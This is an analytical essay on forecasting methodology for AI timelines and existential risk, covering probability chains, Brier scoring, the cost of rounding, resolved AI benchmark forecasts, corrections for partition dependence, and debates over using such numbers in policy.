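A forecaster who believes that each of five steps has an 85 per cent chance, but rounds to the nearest ten, may write either 80 or 90. If she rounds every step the same way, multiplying them gives 33 or 59 per cent instead of the 44 her beliefs imply. Rounding some steps up and others down would partly cancel out. But when a forecast is a weighted average of two curves, rounding the weight by five points changes the result by at most five points.

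The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He multiplied six judged probabilities and arrived at about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. The first probability was a timeline forecast, the chance that sufficiently capable systems would become feasible by 2070.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to a date. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require widespread use by 2043, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

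| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
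| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Eight of the ten values are multiples of 5. Some come from short calculations. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a 10 per cent chance of a depression by 2043 and a 50 per cent chance that it would delay AGI past that date, which leaves a 95 per cent chance that no depression causes such a delay. The less round 16 per cent came from combining distributions for the compute AGI needs and the future cost of hardware. But those distributions also contain guesses, such as an 80 per cent chance that AGI's compute needs will be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's.

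Their estimate of the brain's computation, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, is disputed. It is at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra used, which was about 10¹⁵. A much lower estimate would make AGI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips it needs. If that raised the cost step from 16 to 80 per cent and the production step from 46 to 90, the final probability would rise from 0.4 to nearly 4 per cent, still well below the judges' range.

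Adding ten percentage points to every step, capped at 100 per cent, gives an overall probability of 2.3 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, a typical step would need a probability of about 79 per cent, compared with about 58 per cent in their table. Rounding therefore cannot explain why they disagree with the judges, though it could easily explain the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent.

### The objection to long chains

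Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the main objection themselves, that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low number. They name two mistakes that would make the result unfairly low. One is leaving out alternative routes to the same outcome. Suppose the usual route to fast learning has a 40 per cent chance of working, and another route would work in 30 per cent of the cases where it fails. Including the second route raises the step's probability to 58 per cent, which increases the final probability by nearly half.

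The other mistake is to judge each step without assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose two steps each have a 50 per cent chance on their own, but the second has a 90 per cent chance once the first has succeeded. The chance that both succeed is 45 per cent, but multiplying the two separate estimates gives 25 per cent.

They answer that their steps are general enough to cover many designs and methods, and that they adjusted for earlier successes. In a world on course for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which raises the probability of the production step. They also expect more danger from regulation and war, which lowers the probabilities of other steps. These adjustments show that they took the problem seriously, and success in the earlier steps should not raise the probability of every later one. But readers cannot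 check whether the adjustments are large enough, because that depends on how governments and companies would behave in a situation nobody has seen.

A careful forecaster could still get too low a result if she is slightly too cautious at every step. Suppose her evidence supports 95 per cent for each of ten steps, which implies 60 per cent overall. If a weak pull towards 50 per cent, with λ at 0.1, lowers each answer to 90.5 per cent, the overall result falls to 37 per cent. The same pull would raise her answers for unlikely steps and make the final probability too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table contains both likely and unlikely steps, so this pull could make their final probability too low or too high.

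They kept their estimate of 0.4 per cent, although they describe it as much lower than the number they would have reached by intuition. Halstead, in a similar position in 2026, moved his model's result towards what felt right. Both choices involve judgement as well as mathematics, because they depend on whether forecasters trust their judgement of the model's parts more than their judgement of the overall probability.

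## Scored forecasts and what rounding costs

Researchers can score a forecast once the event happens or its deadline passes. With enough scored forecasts, they can measure how much accuracy forecasters lose by rounding and compare it with the accuracy lost by misjudging how likely events are.

### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave the event a probability of *p* scores:

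Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and someone with perfect foresight scores 0.

A single score depends partly on luck, so the average over many similar questions is more useful. If *q* is the probability that the evidence supports, then:

average score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

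The first term is uncertainty that the forecaster cannot remove with the evidence she has. The second is the penalty for stating a number other than the one her evidence supports. If she should say 12 per cent but says 10, her average score worsens by 0.0004, from 0.1056 to 0.1060. Rounding to the nearest ten adds at most 0.0025, and about 0.0008 on average if her beliefs are spread evenly over the scale.

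Differences this small are hard to detect between forecasters. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) introduce a set of 1,417 questions about past events for testing AI forecasting systems. They report that it can reveal score differences of 0.004, ten times the difference made by saying 10 instead of 12. Rounding is easier to study because researchers can round one set of forecasts and score both versions against the same events.

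The formula also assumes that 12 per cent was right. If the forecaster's evidence supported only a probability of around 10 per cent, and the other two points were random, removing them would not make the forecast less accurate and might improve it. Only scored forecasts can show whether the extra digits contain information.

### Rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran this test on data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Participants could give any percentage, but about 49 per cent of their answers were multiples of 10 and another 25 per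 cent were other multiples of 5. The remaining quarter were more precise.

Friedman and colleagues wanted to know whether intelligence analysts lose information by using words instead of numbers. A phrase such as "we judge that" means only that something is more likely than not, which divides the scale into two ranges. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and official lists of terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" divide it into seven. The researchers rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its range. With three ranges, for example, every answer from 67 to 100 per cent became 83.3. They then calculated how much each group's average Brier score worsened on each question.

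| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven ranges, narrow at the ends | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

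Superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. Suppose a superforecaster gives 2 per cent to an event that does not happen, which scores 0.0004. Rounding her answer to 7 per cent, the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, worsens the score to about 0.005, which is twelve times as high, although the absolute change is small. A few such questions can dominate an average of percentage losses. On the median question, superforecasters lost 10.2 per cent with seven equal ranges and 1.7 per cent with the official ranges, which are narrower at the ends.

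Most of the information in the superforecasters' finer digits was in answers near 0 and 100. Rounding to seven equal ranges made their scores 86 per cent worse on average for answers in the lowest and highest ranges, compared with 1.8 per cent for answers near 50. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The pattern was weaker among forecasters as a whole. For their most extreme answers, rounding slightly improved the score on the median question, probably because some were overconfident and rounding moved their answers away from 0 and 100.

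Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal ranges into which forecasts could be rounded without detectably reducing accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 ranges, about the number of multiples of ten from 0 to 100. The study's regression implies roughly 3.6 for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster. Small losses are easier to detect for people who made many forecasts, so these numbers partly reflect how many forecasts each person made. They still suggest that most participants' last digits contained little detectable information.

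Friedman and colleagues expected rounding to reduce accuracy more for forecasters who often avoided multiples of ten, but found no such relationship after allowing for how accurate the forecasters were. Education and number skills did not predict the loss from rounding either. The factors that did were accuracy, an hour of training in probability, working in a team and answering more questions. An answer of 63 per cent is therefore not evidence of careful thought, and the forecaster's record is a better guide to whether the 3 is meaningful.

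### Time horizons and feedback

Precision was valuable beyond easy questions that were about to close. Friedman and colleagues separated out 109,240 forecasts of at most 5 or at least 95 per cent made within two weeks of the closing date. They divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead people were forecasting, and found generally consistent results in all of them.

However, even the distant forecasts in this study were short-range by the standards of AI timelines. People made them an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot describe forecasts several years ahead. Earlier work by the same researchers gives some idea of how skill fades over time, though only within a year. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300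 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Participants also got results on many questions, so they could learn from their mistakes. Someone who forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2040 may wait 14 years for one result. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback on accuracy as a basic obstacle to forecasting catastrophic risks, along with the difficulty of finding early events that indicate the long-run outcome. Both obstacles apply to AI timelines. A forecaster can practise on next year's test scores, but nobody has shown that skill at predicting those scores carries over to predicting AGI.

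### AI milestones from the 2022 tournament

Some shorter-range forecasts about AI now have results. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025, when the Institute reviewed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

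The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities in the table, and the Brier scores follow from them.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MATH result | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| The MMLU result | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| The QuALITY result | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
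| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Always saying 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, much better than either group, but the comparison is unfair to the forecasters because the table contains only things that happened. Someone who gave 100 per cent to every AI milestone would score a perfect 0 on these four and do very badly on the milestones that weren't reached.

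The test scores are also harder to interpret because the table uses the results that occurred as the outcomes, rather than thresholds chosen in advance. If each figure is the probability of a result at least that good, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50 per cent over many questions, with individual figures ranging from 0 to 100. An average of 9.7 per cent or lower over four unrelated questions would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. But these four are closely related, because faster progress in language models raises scores on all of them. If they amount to a single question, a figure that low would occur about one time in ten. The superforecasters probably did underestimate AI, but the evidence is weaker than four separate misses would suggest. The experts' average of 24.6 per cent is even less remarkable.

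Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected more change than superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The AI results alone therefore don't show that experts are better forecasters in general.

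Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. It had hoped that short-range accuracy would help identify whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far the scores give little reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters more.

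More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9. If he does, the experts will do better, scoring 0.83 to the superforecasters' 0.98. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will do better, scoring 0.0001 to the experts' 0.0081. The superforecasters' forecast was better if the probability in 2022 was below 5 per cent, and the experts' was better if it was above that, but one answer from Bostrom cannot show which was the case.

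### Panel forecasts for 2026

The Institute's expert panel more recently forecast the best results AI would achieve by the end of 2026. Those questions remain open, but the final answers can't be lower than the best results so far. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the top score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026).

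GPT-5.2 reached the experts' forecast for 2030 almost five years early, but the test was very small. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14 per cent corresponds to about two. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' prediction was clearly too low, but a difference of three problems is a poor measure of how far AI had advanced.

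In the spring of 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. That forecast could still prove accurate, but only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

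Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several forecasts, including his own as a member of the panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most panellists, but AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. If mathematicians confirm the proof, his forecast will score 0.86.

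Todd had publicly argued for early AGI, so he has some interest in showing that others underestimated the pace of progress. But he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. His own forecast of AI company revenue may turn out too high.

His explanation for his early errors involves a choice that timeline modellers also face. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or return to its older rate, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. METR's figures at the time give an idea of how large an error that choice can produce. If time horizons double every 7 months, they grow about 6-fold in 18 months, and if they double every 3.5 months, they grow about 35-fold. The halfway forecast, measured in doublings, is about 14-fold, which is too low by a factor of more than two if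 the faster trend continues. An even split may still have been reasonable in early 2025, since the slower trend might have returned.

Another group of forecasters did much better on some of the same kinds of test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median answers with the results at the end of 2025. The scores in brackets include o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

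| Test | Score when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. On FrontierMath, the median participant predicted 40 per cent for the end of 2025. Months later, Todd predicted only 32 per cent for the end of 2026. Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, so a reader cannot correct a new forecast just by moving its dates earlier.

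### Comparing rounding with being wrong

Comparing the 0.0004 penalty for saying 10 per cent instead of 12 with the superforecasters' score of 0.95 on the Olympiad is misleading, because the first is an average over many questions and the second is the result of one. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 2.3 per cent will score 0.95 about once in every 43 such questions. A fairer comparison uses the average penalty in both cases, which depends on the probability the evidence supported.

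| Stated probability | Probability the evidence supports | Average cost in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.0004 |
| 0% | 4% | 0.0016 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.0025 |
| 2.3% | 8.6% (the experts' figure) | 0.004 |
| 2.3% | 25% | 0.052 |
| 2.3% | 50% | 0.23 |

Nobody knows what probability the evidence available in 2022 supported for an Olympiad gold by 2025. If it was 25 per cent, the expected scoring penalty for the superforecasters' answer was about 130 times the penalty for rounding 12 per cent to 10. If it was the experts' 8.6 per cent, the penalty was about 10 times as large. The expected penalty grows with the square of the error, so forecasters can usually improve their scores far more by understanding AI progress better than by adding a digit.

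Some scoring rules can penalise rounding to zero much more than other rounding. The logarithmic score, a common measure, uses the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so a forecast of 0 per cent for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. About 19 per cent of the answers in the geopolitical data were 0 or 100 per cent, so Friedman and colleagues had to change these to 1 and 99 per cent before using the logarithmic score.

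The Brier score also gives no extra weight to errors about disasters. Saying 1 per cent when the correct probability is 5 worsens the expected score by 0.0016, the same amount as saying 50 when it is 54. For a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, the first error makes the expected number of deaths a fifth of what it should be, while the second lowers it by less than a tenth.

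For practised forecasters answering short-range questions, the tournament data justify some trust in fine distinctions, especially near 0 and 100. No comparable test exists for long-range AI dates, and one would be hard to run. Suppose the evidence supports a 63 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, and one forecaster says 63 while another rounds to 60. The first forecaster's score will be better by 0.0009 on average, but the difference between their scores on any single question varies by about 0.03 through luck. They would need to answer roughly 4,000 unrelated questions before the scores could make us fairly confident that 63 was the better answer. Forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2040 don't count as three such questions, because a single arrival date settles all of them.

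## Better ways of asking, and whether to publish a single number

Researchers may wait decades to score a forecast of AGI, but they can look for distortions now by asking the same question in different ways. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to obtain probabilities from experts, lists the tendency to spread probability evenly across categories among the known biases. One remedy it describes is to compare experts' past estimates with the true values and adjust their new estimates accordingly. That is impossible for AGI until it arrives, so for now any correction has to rely on differences among the answers.

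### Estimating the pull from the answers

Clemen and Ulu proposed such a correction in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. It relies on the λ model, in which a stated probability is a mixture of an equal split and the probability the evidence supports. When a forecaster answers separate yes-or-no questions, the equal split is always 50 per cent and adds the same amount to every answer, so subtracting one answer from another removes that amount.

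Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040, and λ is 0.3. She states 22 per cent for 2030 and 43 per cent for 2040. The difference is 21 points, or 0.7 times the 30 points that her evidence supports for the years in between. If someone asks her directly whether AI will arrive between 2031 and 2040, she says 36 per cent, because the equal split has added 15 points to that answer too. Comparing 36 with 21 gives λ:

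λ = 2 × (direct answer − difference between the other two) = 2 × (36% − 21%) = 0.3

Dividing 21 by 0.7 then recovers the 30 per cent. The arithmetic works only if the pull is equally strong in all three questions. Clemen and Ulu present evidence that the method reduces partition dependence, but they describe it as preliminary.

A survey could also estimate the pull by giving different lists to two random groups. One group would choose between "by 2040" and "after 2040 or never". The other would see "by 2040", "2041 to 2060", "2061 to 2080", "2081 to 2100" and "after 2100 or never". If the groups' average answers for "by 2040" were 43 and 34 per cent, then:

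λ = (43% − 34%) / (50% − 20%) = 0.3

probability supported by the evidence = (43% − 0.3 × 50%) / (1 − 0.3) = 40%

A simpler approach is to average the two answers, which gives 38.5 per cent. But averaging doesn't remove the pull. It only changes the target to 35 per cent, halfway between the two equal splits, so it works well here because 40 happens to be close to 35. It does much worse for an unlikely event:

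| Evidence supports | λ with two options | λ with five options | Answer with two options | Answer with five options | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 43% | 34% | 38.5% | 40% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 18.5% | 9.5% | 14% | 5% |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 43% | 30% | 36.5% | 38% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 11% |

In the last two rows, the pull is stronger in the longer list, so the correction gives the wrong figure. It can also give an impossible one: if λ were 0.1 with five options, the corrected figure for the 5 per cent event would be minus 2.5 per cent. A third group, given a three-option list, would provide a check, since the model predicts that they would answer 38 per cent in the first row.

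Chance also affects the estimate of 0.3 for λ. With 170 people in each group and answers that typically vary by 25 points, the estimate could easily have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5, giving a corrected probability from 36 to 44 per cent. For an event near the middle of the scale, the correction is smaller than its margin of error.

### A test with coin tosses

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, examined whether the pull stays constant from one list to another. His model assumes that people want to report something close to what they believe but also prefer to remain noncommittal. If *s* is the probability a person believes, then:

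stated probability = *s*ᵃ / (sum of *s*ᵃ over all the options)

When *a* is 1, she reports her belief, and when it is 0, she gives every option an equal share. When *a* is above 1, her answers are more uneven than her beliefs.

He applied the model to an earlier experiment in which 308 students at Berkeley judged how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The true probabilities are known, so he could calculate which value of *a* best fitted the answers to each list.

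| Options shown | Best-fitting *a* |
|---|---|
| Each number of heads from 0 to 10 | 0.82 |
| 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 2.17 |
| 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 0.05 |
| One number of heads, or any other | 0.70 |

With three options, the students gave each almost exactly a third, although the true probabilities are 38, 25 and 38 per cent. With five options, their answers were more uneven than the true probabilities, so a correction that assumed a pull towards 20 per cent would have made the answers less accurate. Suleymanov's explanation is that people's confidence depends on which events they are asked to judge. The students were apparently sure that five heads was much more likely than any other result in the five-option list.

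This is a problem for the two-list method, which needs one value of λ for both lists. Suleymanov had more success with yes-or-no questions. He assumed the same pull for all 11 and required the beliefs he recovered to total 100 per cent, which fixed *a* at about 0.70. The recovered beliefs fitted the students' answers to the 11-option list with a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the true probabilities. But he chose the best value of *a* separately for each list, so this was an easier test than predicting the answers outright.

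A survey of AI researchers could use the same idea by asking about each of five date ranges in a separate yes-or-no question. Under the simpler λ model, the total exceeds 100 per cent by an amount that depends only on λ and the number of ranges, *n*:

λ = (total − 1) / (*n*/2 − 1)

A total of 145 per cent would give a λ of 0.3. Researchers would have to estimate λ from the experts themselves, because the strength of the pull varies a lot between groups. In a version of the coin experiment with 104 food court customers, the best single value of *a* was 0.23, compared with 0.69 for the students.

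Asking one person several versions of a question creates another bias. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, analysed two sets of probabilities from experts who had answered online or in a workbook. The experts' earlier answers influenced their later ones, and the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they shared a screen. A researcher who has just answered 43 per cent to the yes-or-no question will probably stay near 43 when she sees five options, which hides part of the options' effect on her answer. Giving each version to a different group avoids this. Prava and colleagues instead modelled the influence of earlier answers and corrected for it, because careful design had not removed it.

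### Asking for dates instead of percentages

In a fixed-probabilities question, the respondent gives a date for each stated probability, such as the year by which she thinks arrival is 25 per cent likely. These dates are called quantiles. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, compared this format with the usual one, in which people divide 100 per cent among ranges.

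They recruited 1,147 people online and asked them sets of six forecasting questions about quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a future date. In one format, people gave values for 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent. In the other, they divided 100 per cent among five ranges. Everyone answered two of the sets twice, once in each format, several surveys apart.

| Measure | Quantiles | Ranges |
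|---|---|---|
| Consistency of a person's accuracy within a set (Cronbach's α, where 1 is highest) | 0.54 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.56 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of differences in accuracy that could be predicted from three other surveys | 66% | 17% |

Quantiles were clearly better than probabilities for ranges at identifying good forecasters, partly because of how the two formats are scored. In simulations, good and bad forecasters got similar scores for ranges when the result fell near the expected value. When the result was far from the expected value, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities could get a perfect score.

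Zhu and colleagues did not measure partition dependence, and a question format can rank people reliably while shifting all their answers in the same direction. Their results therefore can't settle whether the dates or the percentages in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were closer to the truth. Even for exchange rates, the results don't show directly which format was more accurate, because the study scored the two formats with different measures.

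Quantiles also confused some people. The five values should rise from the 5 per cent quantile to the 95 per cent quantile, but some participants entered them in reverse, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve. A survey program could catch both mistakes as people typed.

People who doubt that AI will ever arrive still have no year to enter for 90 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey avoided this by asking for dates that assume AGI arrives before 2100. Readers can convert these into overall dates using the chance that AGI arrives this century. The median expert put that chance at 80 per cent, so an overall probability of 50 per cent corresponds to 62.5 per cent (50 divided by 80) among the dates that assume arrival. That is halfway between the experts' 50 per cent date, 2050, and their 75 per cent date, 2065, so the overall 50 per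 cent date is around 2057, seven years later than the one in the headlines.

### Asking for a range

People could also give a lower and an upper probability. In principle this removes the need for an ignorance prior, because someone who knows nothing can answer "0 to 100 per cent" for every option, however many there are. Michael Smithson and Carl Segale tested this in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. In two studies of people without special training, the ranges still depended on which options were listed. However, when a question suggested one list and the correct list was different, some people widened their ranges to cover the probabilities implied by both. For the Sunday question, that would mean answering "14 to 50 per cent", which at least warns the reader that the options can be counted in two ways.

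Some critics of AI timeline models think forecasters should use imprecise probabilities for a more basic reason. In an online exchange with the forecasters, one critic gave the example of a modeller who can't decide whether the median for some input should be 40 or 50. If she has no reason to prefer either number, or can't weigh the reasons on each side, the critic said she should carry the whole range from 40 to 50 through the calculation. She can still exclude values that her evidence counts against. For example, the critic thought a median of 2060 for AGI was unreasonable given the pace of progress.

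This differs from giving a wide distribution, because the median itself is uncertain. Suppose a forecaster using Kokotajlo's three-number formula accepts a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, but cannot decide whether AI speeds up programming today by a factor of 1.5 or 3. The wait is 26 months if the factor is 1.5 and 16 months if it is 3. Counting from August 2026, her median is somewhere between December 2027 and October 2028. An 80 per cent interval would be much wider, since it would also cover everything that might make the formula wrong.

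One reply was that the critic's argument would count against giving a median for any unprecedented event, even though forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual ones. The critic answered that past success shows only that people can forecast some subjects to some degree of precision. That fairly describes the short-range geopolitical tournaments. A forecaster who disagreed with the critic accepted that nobody could know the inputs precisely, but valued the models for offering a framework and making the reasoning visible. A range would do both just as well as a single number.

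Deciding where a range should begin and end is harder. Someone who can't justify 40 per cent over 45 will also struggle to justify a lower limit of 10 per cent over 12. Starting with the widest possible range does not help, because she may then never learn anything (Lassiter 2020). Suppose she considers every starting opinion about an unknown chance of success, including some so firm that a billion trials would barely change them. After 100 failures in a row, those firm opinions would still cover almost every probability between 0 and 100 per cent, so her range would be as wide as before. Lassiter prefers to assign probabilities to the possible chances of success, which allows learning but requires some arbitrary choices.

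A range may not settle a decision. For example, a safety project might be worth funding if the chance of advanced AI by 2030 is above 25 per cent, when the forecast is 10 to 40 per cent. A funder who takes the midpoint, or who plans for the worst and uses 40, is back to a single number. Supporters of ranges can reply that the evidence does not settle this decision and a single figure would hide that. If the range were 30 to 60 per cent, its exact limits would hardly matter, because every value in it favours the project. A range is therefore most useful to someone who knows her threshold, and it should be published with the reasons for its limits.

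### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using p(doom) figures in policy, partly on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts AI development burdens people who may reasonably disagree, so it owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate is not an explanation. They also point to the spread of opinion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion with money at stake.

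Defenders of forecasting answer that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the chance of a catastrophe and would cost 1 per cent as much as the catastrophe itself. The restriction is worth imposing if the chance without it is above 2 per cent. A government that agrees with these figures but rejects the restriction is acting as if the chance were lower. The tournament's estimates fall on both sides of 2 per cent, so the decision depends on which experts' estimates the government accepts.

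Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". A reader replied under the essay that such policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk, given how little anyone knows. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly addressed this in the essay by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the risk, and the claim that restrictions would backfire still needs evidence.

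A second defence of numbers is that words hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that numbers hide it too. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. But the example is at least as good an argument for numbers, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she meant 15 per cent.

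They also argue that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks from a forecaster's track record. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is just as good but never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

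These figures are so large because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which leaves a lot to luck. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough. A crude check needs even fewer. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her figures are probably too high, because there would be only a 5 per cent chance of that if she were right. The main obstacle, which Narayanan and Kapoor also mention, is that skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to human extinction, which resembles none of them.

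They also suspect that scoring rules encourage inflated answers. Suppose a forecaster finds 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent equally plausible. Her best answer under a standard scoring rule is the mean, 3.7 per cent, although her middle estimate is 1 per cent. The mean misleads only readers who mistake it for her middle estimate, and it is the right figure for a decision about spending because it accounts for the possibility that the risk is 10 per cent.

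Publishing forecasts can also influence later ones. The tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers to questions that nobody could score in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future participants to start from the published medians and adjust slightly. Estimates could then converge without any new evidence about AI, which would look like growing agreement among experts.

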